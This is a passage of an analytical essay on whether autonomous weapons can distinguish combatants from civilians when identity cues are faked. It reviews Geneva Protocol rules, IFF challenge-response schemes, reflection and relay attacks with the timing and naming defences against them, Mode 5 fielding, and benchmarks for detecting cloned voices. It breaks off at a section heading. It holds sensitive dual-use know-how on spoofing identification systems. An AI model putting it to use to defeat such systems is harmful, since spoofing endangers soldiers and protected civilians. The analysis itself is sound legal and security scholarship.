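# Can Autonomous Weapons Tell Combatants from Civilians When Identity Can Be Faked?

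## What distinction requires and how deception can defeat it

Distinction is the duty under the law of war to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It must rely on its sensors to detect identity cues, such as a coded radio reply, the outline of a tank, a uniform, or a pair of raised hands. People can fake many of these cues, which is called spoofing. A weapon that cannot handle spoofing may attack people whom the law protects, or spare people who are about to attack.

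An autonomous weapon flying over a road near the front line sends a radio query to a vehicle. The vehicle's transponder, a device that answers such queries automatically, replies with a code that belongs to an ambulance. This reply may not prove that the vehicle is an ambulance.

Some law covers the electronic identification of medical transports, but little of it applies to road vehicles. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) contains the 1993 text of the identification rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the victims of international armed conflicts. Under these rules, medical transports may carry ordinary aviation or maritime radar transponders. The authorities assign each transport a code and notify all the parties to the conflict. For land vehicles, the opposing sides need a special agreement to set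 up a similar system. The clearest precedent is in aviation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reported in 1991 that the International Civil Aviation Organization had let it use an exclusive radar code, from December 1988, for flights taking prisoners of war and the wounded home.

Even if the two sides have made such an agreement, the reply proves little, because under the annex's first article the signals do not create a right to protection. An ambulance with a dead transponder keeps its protection, so silence is not a reason to shoot. A truck full of infantry gains no protection by sending the ambulance's code. A real ambulance hauling ammunition sends a genuine code, and it can lose its protection for that, but under the Protocol only after a warning goes unheeded. Someone has to build that warning into the weapon or give it on the weapon's behalf. The code works because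 every party knows it, including the enemy, and anyone who knows a fixed code can try to send it. The reply is therefore a good reason to hold fire and look again, but it doesn't settle whether the target is protected.

### The rules, and whom they bind

Article 48 of the Protocol sets the basic rule that the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only at military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its user cannot aim at a specific military objective. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage.

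Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. It covers only doubt about whether someone is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action. A warm shape on a thermal camera that could be a tractor or a gun carrier arguably falls outside the article's plain words, because nobody yet knows whether it is normally a civilian object.

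Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight): people in the enemy's hands, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. To keep this protection, they must not commit hostile acts or try to escape. The article covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat, so an honest failure to notice is not automatically an excuse. What an attacker should notice depends on the vantage point. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a person before firing, with a helicopter crew above, who often cannot.

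Article 57 adds two duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for certainty. The duty to cancel is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon that has flown out of radio contact, because the weapon can then detect a mistake only through its own sensors, which an adversary will try to deceive.

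As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, which numbered 175 as of June 2025 according to Kris Yotam's wiki page *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law, which grows out of the practice of states, binds these countries too. Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on Customary International Humanitarian Law*, listed the rules that an ICRC study found to be customary. They include distinction, verification, and the protection of medical transports and persons hors de combat. Some are worded less strictly than in the treaty. The customary rule on persons hors de combat covers those whom the attacker recognises, but omits the words "should be recognized", and the rule on cancelling an attack requires only that the attacker do everything feasible.

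The main gap is in the rules on doubt, since none of the ten rules on distinction in the list contains a presumption of civilian status. For years, the US Department of Defense denied in its Law of War Manual that the two doubt articles reflect custom. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* calls the department's departure from that position the most striking feature of the 2023 amendments. Under the revised text, attackers must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information they have indicates a military objective. This is the department's view and not necessarily the whole government's, but it brings the largest non-party much closer to the treaty on how to treat doubt, which matters most when a cue may be false.

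### Weapons that select their own targets

Governments and scholars still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is (Tan, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, July 2026). The definition given at the start follows the US Department of Defense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and note that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share it. In 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the definition much, since a weapon built to hit only equipment can kill people with falling debris. The British defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and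 direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

Under the standard view, many of the weapons that count as autonomous in 2025 and 2026 are neither new nor especially sophisticated. *Bombs, Bots* lists the close-in guns most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, anti-radiation missiles that home in on radio emissions, certain anti-tank weapons, and many loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target to appear. It adds that the war between Russia and Ukraine has brought various increasingly autonomous systems into wide use. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November 2026, also include landmines.

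As Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with target profiles programmed beforehand, and the weapon's surroundings, not its user, trigger the final use of force. The user may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where, or when. An adversary who can manipulate the surroundings can influence whether it fires.

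No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so the general rules above apply. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

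Weapons that target objects have a different task from weapons that target people. An anti-tank weapon mostly has to recognise a tank, which *Bombs, Bots* argues is a fairly simple exercise in object recognition. It also argues that distinction governs how people use a weapon, not the weapon itself. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armoured ones can still be lawful to use, depending on how many such vehicles are nearby, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and how valuable the attack is. According to the article, a reliable system's mistakes should also be fairly predictable. This account of the law seems right, but the point about predictability assumes that look-alikes appear by accident. A commander can estimate how many bulldozers are working in a district, but would find it much harder to estimate how many decoy tanks an enemy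 will put there next week after learning what the weapon detects.

Distinction is harder for weapons that target people than for those that target objects such as tanks, though the two classes overlap because tanks have crews, who can surrender. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, argued in *Targeting People* (2019) for banning weapons that target people outright, partly because the legal categories do not correspond to anything a sensor can measure.

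### Status and conduct

The law makes people targetable through their status or their conduct. Members of a state's armed forces, other than medical and religious personnel, have combatant status, so the enemy may attack them whatever they are doing, unless they are hors de combat. Article 36 puts members of an organised armed group with a continuous combat function in the same position. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities remains a civilian, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law explains, but this conduct removes their protection from attack for as long as it lasts. What counts as direct participation is contentious enough that the ICRC devoted a volume of interpretive guidance to it.

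No single cue shows both status and conduct. A uniform is evidence of status, and Article 44 of the Protocol requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack or, where the nature of the fighting rules that out, at least to carry their arms openly. But medics and soldiers who have just surrendered wear uniforms too. Firing a rifle at troops is evidence of conduct but doesn't show status, which matters once the firing stops, because a soldier is still a target then and a civilian may not be. Holding a rifle shows neither, since the Protocol allows medical staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The organization Article 36 concludes that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

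Objects divide in a similar way. A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a house becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. The ambulance's code, even when genuine, can help show what the vehicle is but not what the crew is doing with it.

### What a deception achieves

Sorting deceptions by the mistake they cause is most useful, because the mistake determines who gets hurt. In the table, IFF (identification friend or foe) refers to a system in which a coded radio question must receive the right coded answer.

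| The mistake | Example | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy taken for friend | A hostile aircraft returns the right answer to an IFF query | The weapon user's own forces, whom the aircraft can now reach |
| Enemy taken for protected | A troop carrier sends an ambulance's code | The user's own forces, and later the crews and patients of real ambulances |
| Civilian or friend taken for enemy | Someone makes a civilian car appear to give off an enemy radar's signal | The people in the car or, when the victim is a friend, the user's own troops (fratricide) |
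| Decoy taken for target | A dummy tank stands in a field | The user, who wastes a munition, and anyone living near the field |

An enemy who passes for a friend or an ambulance causes the weapon to hold its fire. Sparing a target does not violate the rule of distinction, so the immediate harm is military. Decoys and false enemies draw fire, which can kill civilians immediately. Using a decoy is ordinarily a lawful ruse, whereas faking protected status in order to kill is perfidy, but even a lawful decoy such as a dummy tank endangers civilians nearby.

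Each mistake can also lead to the other. A commander who has lost soldiers to a false ambulance has a strong reason to make the weapon ignore the code, which removes whatever protection the code gave real ambulances. Setting the weapon to trust the code again lets the troop carrier pass as an ambulance. Most technical remedies for spoofing involve some form of this tradeoff.

Spoofing differs from hiding, jamming and breakdown, which all leave the weapon short of evidence. Hiding removes a true cue, as when a crew drapes a tank in netting or switches off its radio. Jamming drowns the cue in noise. In a breakdown, equipment fails by accident, as when a friendly aircraft's transponder stops working. The law addresses missing evidence, at least for people, through the presumption in Article 50(1). A designer can turn that presumption into a simple instruction not to attack without positive evidence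 of an enemy. If the designer instead lets the weapon treat silence as hostile, a failed transponder can lead it to kill a friendly pilot. The advocacy group Article 36 has a related worry about weapons confined to a cleared zone, where the people inside may have to show that they are not targets.

When spoofing succeeds, the sensor picks up a clear signal that matches the target profile, and the software reports high confidence. The presumption in favour of civilians applies in case of doubt, so a good fake avoids triggering it.

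## How coded radio identification works and how it is deceived

Early IFF had the same weakness as the ambulance's fixed code. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, describes rotating rods that the US Navy mounted on a destroyer in 1939 to make its radar echo pulse recognisably. An enemy could easily have copied the rods. Modern military IFF sends a new challenge each time, and only equipment with a secret key can compute the correct reply.

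### Challenge and response

Anderson's chapter *Protocols*, in the textbook *Security Engineering*, reduces the basic scheme to two messages. Every friendly aircraft and air-defence unit holds the same secret key, K. When a fighter detects an unknown aircraft, the fighter's interrogator transmits a random number, N, called the challenge. A friendly aircraft's transponder encrypts N with K and returns the result. The fighter does the same calculation and checks that the two results match. A match shows that someone holding K encrypted N.

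This scheme defeats simple replay. Suppose an enemy records one challenge, N, and its correct answer, {N}K, on Monday. On Tuesday the fighter sends a different number, M. The correct answer is now {M}K, which the enemy has not recorded and cannot calculate without the key. The recording is useful only if a challenge repeats, so designers draw challenges from a very large set. Anderson says that challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted mode of NATO's Mark XII system, are 32 bits long. The interrogator sends a different valid challenge each time, typically 250 times a second.

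Mode 4 replies are cruder than {N}K. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the transponder answers with three pulses, which can begin after any of 16 delays. If the right delay depends on the challenge and every delay is equally likely, an enemy who guesses will be right one time in 16. An interrogator can reduce this risk by sending several challenges, since an enemy would guess five in a row correctly only about once in a million attempts (16⁵ = 1,048,576).

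### Reflection and relay

An enemy without the key can still pass the test by getting the answer from a unit on the challenger's side that has the key. In Anderson's example, an enemy bomber, B, approaches a fighter, F, and its wingman, W, which both carry interrogators and transponders.

1. F sends the challenge N to B.
2. B sends N on to W, as a friendly aircraft would if it wanted W to identify itself.
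3. W's transponder returns the correct answer, {N}K, to B.
4. B sends {N}K to F as its own answer.

This is a reflection attack. The challenge was fresh and the cipher worked, but the reply proves only that F's wingman is a friend.

In a relay attack, the friendly unit that supplies the answer can be far away. The enemy needs one radio in range of the interrogator, another in range of the friendly unit, and a fast link between the two radios.

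The best-known account of a relay attack may not be true. A South African Air Force officer told Anderson that Cuban-flown MiG fighters used one to get through South Africa's air defences in the late 1980s, during the war in Angola. He said the MiGs waited until South African bombers were raiding a target in Angola, then flew openly towards Namibia. When the air defences challenged them, the MiGs relayed the signals to Angolan batteries, which transmitted them to one of the bombers and sent its answers back to the MiGs. After Anderson published the story, a former officer in South Africa's communications security agency objected that the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had been significant in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. *Software and Security Engineering*, a set of Cambridge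 lecture notes by Kleppmann, presents the Angolan story as fact but dates it to the late 1990s.

Car thefts provide firmer evidence that relays work. A keyless car sends a challenge to its key, and a thief can relay the signals between a car on the street and a key inside the house. Anderson reports that car thefts in the UK rose 56% in 2017 and another 9% in 2018, although about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved plugging a device into the car's diagnostic port instead.

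### Timing, names and antennas

A relay delays the reply, and the interrogator can measure the delay. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the target is d metres away, the signals in a direct exchange make a round trip of 2d metres. The transponder adds a processing delay, which the interrogator has to account for. If the target instead gets the answer from a friend r metres from it, the signals cover 2d + 2r metres. The reply is therefore late by 2r/300 microseconds, plus any delay in the relay equipment. For a friend 50 km from the target, that is 100,000/300, or about 333 microseconds.

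The interrogator can detect the delay because the radar echo measures d separately. On the radar screen, the relayed reply would appear 50 km behind the aircraft. The enemy cannot make up the lost time, because the signals travel at the speed of light and the answer does not exist until the friend's transponder has computed it. The same check can catch a reflection attack. If W is flying beside F, the target is about equally far from both, so the signals travel twice as far as they should.

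Timing is a weaker defence against relays when the friend is close to the target. An enemy aircraft 300 metres behind a friendly one could relay the friendly aircraft's answers, adding only 2 microseconds of travel time. The interrogator must also allow for deliberate variation in reply times, such as Mode 4's 16 delays, and a loose time limit proves very little. In Anderson's example, a correct answer within 20 milliseconds shows only that someone with the cryptographic key is within about 2,000 miles. For cars, Anderson recommends radio chips that measure the distance to the car key to within 10 cm, since cryptography alone cannot stop a relay.

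Another defence is to make the transponder include its own name in the encrypted answer, so that B must return {B,N}K. In the reflection attack, F would then receive {W,N}K, recognise its wingman's name and reject the answer. F must also recognise its own challenges, in case the enemy bounces one straight back at it. Names help less against a relay through a distant friend, because the answer then carries that friend's genuine callsign. F can reject it only if it has information that the friend is somewhere else. A fighter may get that information from a command aircraft, but an autonomous weapon that left an hour ago and has lost its radio link may have only a list of valid callsigns.

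The interrogator's directional antenna points along the radar beam, which limits where an answer can come from and lets the system match each reply to one target. The antenna also leaks some energy sideways, which could trigger transponders elsewhere. Some Mark XII interrogators therefore send an extra pulse in every direction except that of the beam, and a transponder that receives this pulse more strongly than the query does not reply. This keeps a friendly aircraft off to one side from answering and being mistaken for the target. An enemy aircraft could still retransmit a friendly answer, but it would have to carry the relay equipment itself. Anderson judges that direction and timing together make relays against Mark XII difficult.

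### How a reply reveals position

A transponder replies with its own power, so listeners can pick up the reply from much farther away than a faint radar echo. In January 1944, decrypted German messages showed the Allies that the Germans were querying the IFF sets on British and American bombers and tracking them at twice the normal radar range. Anderson reports that some experts wanted to abandon IFF because a single pilot in a formation of hundreds might ignore orders and leave his set on over enemy territory.

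The remedy was to authenticate the query as well as the answer. A Mode 4 query begins with four timing pulses, then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data that show it comes from a friend. The transponder ignores any query without valid data. But an enemy can record a valid query and send it again. This can succeed because a transponder that has not received the query before has no simple way to detect that it is old.

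Changing the valid queries often closes this gap. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system that changed them automatically, and the Mark XV, a planned successor to Mark XII, might have changed its codes every second. That would have required closely synchronised clocks in thousands of transponders around the world. The US cancelled the Mark XV in 1990 because of its growing complexity and cost.

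Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they turned off Mark XII as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) notes that pilots still face a dilemma, because going silent to hide from the enemy also makes an aircraft harder for allies to identify. A weapon programmed to attack aircraft that do not answer is therefore likely to attack some friendly ones that are hiding.

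### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

NATO forces eventually adopted Mode 5 as the replacement. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the fiscal year 2014 report of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes the changes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the encryption of both queries and replies. A new waveform carries the data, and each aircraft waits a random time before replying so that replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap.

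The most relevant change for autonomous weapons is a format called lethal interrogation. A platform sends this final query just before it fires, and a friendly transponder responds even if its crew has put it on standby. A pilot can therefore leave ordinary queries unanswered and still have some protection from friendly missiles. Lethal interrogation can't help a pilot whose transponder has failed.

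A major test off the US East Coast in June 2013 found many of the participating systems compatible with one another. But two of the most important missile systems needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation: Patriot, the ground-based system that shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over the military data link because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. DOT&E expected upgrades over the following years and reported a plan to declare full capability in fiscal 2020.

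Mode 5 has been fielded slowly but widely. An earlier DOT&E report records that the US Navy approved full-rate production in July 2012. Defense Daily's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft for IFF Mode 5 Mandate by Next June* reports that the NSA, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020. Britain has spent £260 million fitting it to 31 types of equipment and more than 400 individual platforms, according to DE&S's *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, an undated article by the defence ministry's procurement arm. Armada International's *À La Mode* reports a $90 million contract to equip the Italian army and navy.

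The technology is also reaching smaller weapons. Stickney, in *NATO Selects ASELSAN to Integrate Secure Friend-or-Foe Identification Into MANPADS*, describes a NATO agreement with a Turkish company to add Mode 5 to shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. In September 2026, BAE Systems (2026) announced the certification of a new combined interrogator and transponder for aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, reported that it still needed integration and testing on the F-16 fighter. Because this is a new model, the announcement doesn't mean that F-16s had been flying without Mode 5. The deadline and the British figures suggest that Mode 5 is now normal in NATO's main forces, but they provide little evidence about partners outside NATO or about cheap drones.

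### Keys, allies and new attacks on ciphers

An enemy who captures a working key does not need a relay, because the enemy's own transponder can compute the right answer and send it with a plausible name, at the right time and from the right direction. The system remains compromised until its users create and distribute new keys.

Frequent key changes limit the damage but create work. Some US Army air-defence units in Europe claimed that handling IFF keys was so onerous that it stifled proper training with the system, according to a 1992 briefing cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1993 the US was developing electronic distribution, in which headquarters would transmit partial keys and a local computer would turn them into complete ones. An enemy could not use an intercepted partial key by itself, and nobody would have to carry the complete key on paper.

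Garage-door and parking systems often limit the effect of theft by giving each token its own key, derived from a master key. Someone who extracts the key from one token can copy only that token. Volkswagen took a more dangerous approach and for years used the same master keys in millions of cars. Separate keys help less in IFF, because any device that checks answers must hold the master key or a full list of keys, and air forces want many of their weapons to check answers. A loitering munition with its own interrogator would carry the master key or list over enemy territory and might crash there intact. If it flies out of radio contact, it must also carry every key it will need for the mission.

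Coalitions have to share keys, sometimes with governments that may later become enemies. Syria, for example, fought alongside the US in the 1991 Gulf War. The US can change its keys when a coalition breaks up, but a former ally keeps any equipment it received and what it learned about the design. The Office of Technology Assessment considered giving temporary allies a simpler, compatible IFF system. It concluded that without shared IFF, allies would have to divide the battlefield into separate areas and take special care at the boundaries. More recently, DE&S has stated that without Mode 5, Britain could not deploy on coalition operations overseas.

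No public evidence shows that recent advances in breaking ciphers affect IFF. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and does not mention IFF or military ciphers. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers, and to list the public-key algorithms they use. Public-key algorithms use a pair of keys, one of them public, whereas the IFF scheme described here uses a single shared secret. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

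Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) is more relevant because it concerns AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. But the attack works only on a weakened version of AES and affects no system in use. None of this is evidence that anyone can break Mode 5. A relay would work equally well even if the cipher were perfect.

### What silence leaves open

A valid reply is good evidence that the target is a friend, as long as the keys are secure and the timing fits. Silence is much harder to interpret, because the target could be an enemy, an airliner, a neutral aircraft, or a friend with a broken transponder, an expired key or a crew trying to avoid detection. An enemy can also cause silence by jamming the replies, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that military users considered Mark XII easy to jam. Civilians have no military keys, so they cannot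 give a valid reply. IFF therefore protects the weapon user's own side but does almost nothing to distinguish enemies from civilians.

How forces treat an aircraft that doesn't reply depends on what they are defending. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts defending an aircraft carrier with defending a wide area. One attacker that gets through can cripple a carrier, so in wartime its defenders assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat. Over a wide area, later layers of defence can catch an intruder, so defenders hold fire until they have positive evidence that an aircraft is an enemy. Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War could not gather that evidence themselves and were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many strayed into their zones, but they also contributed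 essentially nothing to defence against aircraft.

IFF is a form of cooperative identification because it depends on the target sending an agreed signal. Positive evidence that a target is an enemy has to come from non-cooperative identification, which relies on features the target does not reveal on purpose, such as its shape, heat, sound or movement. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests first using IFF to sort targets into friends and unknowns, then using non-cooperative sensors to look for enemies among the unknowns.

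| | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| What a match shows | The target is a friend | The target is of a known type, which may indicate an enemy |
| How an enemy can fake it | By relaying a friend's answer or using a captured key | By altering the features that the sensor measures |
| Coverage needed | Nearly every friendly platform must carry it | Each sensor is useful as soon as one unit has it |
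| Range and cost | Longer range and cheaper per platform | Often needs sensitive, expensive sensors |
| What must stay secret | Keys, which users can replace | Signature data and matching methods, which are hard to update in combat |

A target's type does not always show which side it belongs to. In the Gulf War, Syria used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France. Radar can identify a jet engine from the way its spinning blades shift the frequency of the echo, but different aircraft often share an engine. This method can usually tell a fighter from a transport, because fighters have smaller, faster fans. It is much less useful for telling military transports from civilian ones, since the C-17 military transport, for example, has the same type of engine as the Boeing 757 airliner.

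## How voices, phones and civil transponders are faked

Military IFF works because the friendly side shares a secret key. Voices and most civil transponders have no such key. A mobile phone has one, but it identifies the SIM card, not the person carrying the phone.

### How a machine compares voices

Speaker verification means deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person. The person first enrols by recording some speech, which a neural network turns into a vector, a list of numbers that captures how the speaker sounds. When a new recording arrives, the network turns it into a second vector, and the system measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The usual measure, which Tang and Groh (2026) use in *VIPBench*, is cosine similarity:

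c = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Vectors that point the same way give c = 1, and vectors at right angles give 0. If c is above a threshold, say 0.6, the system accepts the speaker.

With a higher threshold, a voice verifier rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. At an EER of 5%, it accepts one in 20 impostors and rejects one in 20 genuine speakers. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) measured an EER of 5% for a standard verifier when the impostors were other people speaking in their own voices, and much higher error rates when the voices were cloned.

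Voice clones do well against verifiers because many text-to-speech systems turn a sample of the victim's voice into a vector of their own, then generate speech to match it. The vector that the verifier computes from this speech tends to be close to the one it has stored for the victim. A few seconds of the victim's speech can be enough. Voice conversion instead keeps a live speaker's words and timing but changes the sound of the voice, so an impostor can hold a conversation.

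A verifier therefore needs a spoofing detector, a separate classifier that looks for traces of synthesis, regardless of who is speaking. Developers train the detector on genuine and fake speech, so its results depend heavily on which fakes were in the training data.

### What ASVspoof 5 tested

ASVspoof 5 is the fifth in a series of international challenges for detectors of fake speech. The genuine speech came from almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks into their own microphones. Contributors built 32 kinds of attack. Teams trained their detectors on eight and tuned them on another eight. The final test used the other 16, which were absent from the training and tuning data, in about 542,000 fake recordings alongside 139,000 genuine ones. Seven of the 16 added a filter designed to mislead the detector, the system that verifies the speaker's identity, or both. Contributors could also try their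 voice clones on stand-in detectors and adjust the clones, which makes the test closer to facing a real adversary than most.

Two standard detectors that had done well in earlier challenges had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team using only the supplied data reached 8.61%, and the best team allowed to add large models trained on other speech reached 2.59%.

An EER overstates how well a detector would work in the field, though, because the evaluator picks the threshold after seeing the answers, while a user has to set it beforehand. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the system with the 2.59% EER accepted every recording, real or fake, because its scores were on the wrong scale. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the results, reports that a simple rescaling greatly reduced the problem.

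The right threshold also depends on how many fakes the user expects. The organisers weighted the two mistakes with

β = (C_miss / C_fa) × (1 − π) / π

where C_miss is the cost of rejecting a genuine voice, C_fa is the cost of accepting a fake, and π is the expected share of fakes. They assumed that accepting a fake costs ten times as much and that 5% of recordings are fake. This gives β = 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9, so a given rate of rejected genuine voices counts almost twice as much as the same rate of accepted fakes. If half of all recordings were fake, β would drop to 0.1, and the detector should reject voices much more readily. An enemy who floods a radio channel with fakes can therefore push a sensible operator into ignoring real people.

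### New generators and poor radio links

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues retested four of the top five detectors from the less restricted contest on recordings from other collections.

| Test recordings | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
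| Celebrities and politicians, from online sources | 6.9–14.7% |

Most of these collections contain older and cruder fakes than ASVspoof 5, so the detectors failed because the fakes were unfamiliar, not more sophisticated. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen generation methods the hardest problem in the field.

Newer generators cause even larger errors. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems, without retraining them. The best had an EER of 28.98%, and four of the eight were at 47% or worse, where guessing would give 50%. On one of the voice-conversion systems, no detector got below 41%. Retraining on samples from the new generators would presumably help, but a weapon's maker has to obtain them first, and an enemy can keep its generator private until it needs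 to use it.

Radio-quality audio makes fake voices harder to detect, though not always predictably. In ASVspoof 5, neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress sound, hurt detection most, followed by narrow-band codecs of roughly telephone quality. In Sharma and Wang's test, MP3 compression raised the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 48.4%. White noise appeared to improve detection, with an EER of about 17%, but Sharma and Wang degraded only the fake recordings, so the detector may have been reacting to the noise itself.

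Some military links compress speech more heavily than any of these tests did. NATO's standard voice coder for narrow channels runs at 2.4 kilobits a second or less, while the lowest rate among the named narrow-band codecs in ASVspoof 5 was about 4 kilobits a second. The NATO coder rebuilds speech from a small set of measurements, so even a real soldier's voice comes out partly artificial. Wang and colleagues warn that neural codecs similarly leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those in fake speech.

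Calls on a battlefield can also be very short. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) deals with degraded clips of 0.5 to 2 seconds, about as long as "cease fire" or "don't shoot". Other researchers are making tests more realistic. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (2025) simulated six speech codecs and five rates of data loss. For *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues collected about 600 hours of speech by sending recordings through services such as Zoom. None of this audio comes from combat radio, though it is closer to it than studio recordings are.

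### How well people do

Human listeners are only a limited safeguard against faked voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with clips from 138 generators. Players were right 68.7% of the time overall, and 61.3% of the time on fakes from commercial services. Since a similar study in 2021, accuracy on fakes had barely changed (from 72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, so players called more than a third of real recordings fake.

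Müller and Choong's own detector scored 94.5% on the same clips. It may have been trained on many similar fakes, since its training data included internal material as well as public collections. That could explain why its score seems inconsistent with Sharma and Wang's results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance on 16 simulated scam calls.

Recognising *who* is speaking is also difficult. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments of whether two recordings came from the same person. Listeners said "same" for 69% of the pairs in which both recordings were real and came from one person, 59% of those that matched a real recording with a clone of that person, and 26% of those with two different real speakers. The voices belonged to public figures, but in most trials the listener could not name the speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026)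 describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted clones as the real speaker around 80% of the time. The gap between 59% and 80% probably reflects different cloning systems and tasks. Soldiers who know their commander well may do better than the listeners in either experiment, at least over a clear line.

### Orders, surrender calls and searches

Military voice checks work best for authenticating orders, because a unit can enrol its few commanders in advance, set a strict threshold for a match, and let a rejected commander try again. An encrypted radio or a code word is still better evidence, since cloning a voice doesn't reveal the encryption key or the code word. Voice checks add most when the enemy has captured a working radio.

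There is little public evidence of cloned orders, and no confirmed public case of a cloned voice causing an autonomous weapon to fire or hold its fire. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site that appeared to show President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. *About aircraft communications, geopositioning, and AI privacy* (Sandvik, 2026) mentions a 2025 conference talk warning that AI could be used to impersonate air traffic controllers and issue false clearances.

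A surrender call differs from an identity check because the weapon has no stored voice to compare it with and doesn't need to know who is speaking. It needs to establish whether a person there means to surrender, which a spoofing detector can't do. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a real man shouting "we surrender" contains genuine human speech. ASVspoof 5's telephone test fed fakes straight into the line, so it did not cover sound that travels through the air from a loudspeaker. Rejecting a real surrender is a worse mistake than accepting a fake one. A soldier who doesn't speak the enemy's language might use a translation app, and a detector could correctly label the voice synthetic although the surrender is real. Software that discards synthetic calls would then expose a protected person to attack. Gestures, covered in the section on uniforms and conduct, have their own problems, but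 they at least show which person is surrendering.

Finding a wanted person by voice is harder than verifying a commander's voice, because the system compares the stored voice with every voice it overhears. If it wrongly accepts 1% of strangers and listens to 100,000 of them, it produces about 1,000 false matches. An enemy could also play a clone of the wanted person's voice over a phone in someone else's house. This is speculation for now, but nothing in the technology rules it out.

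### What a phone identifies

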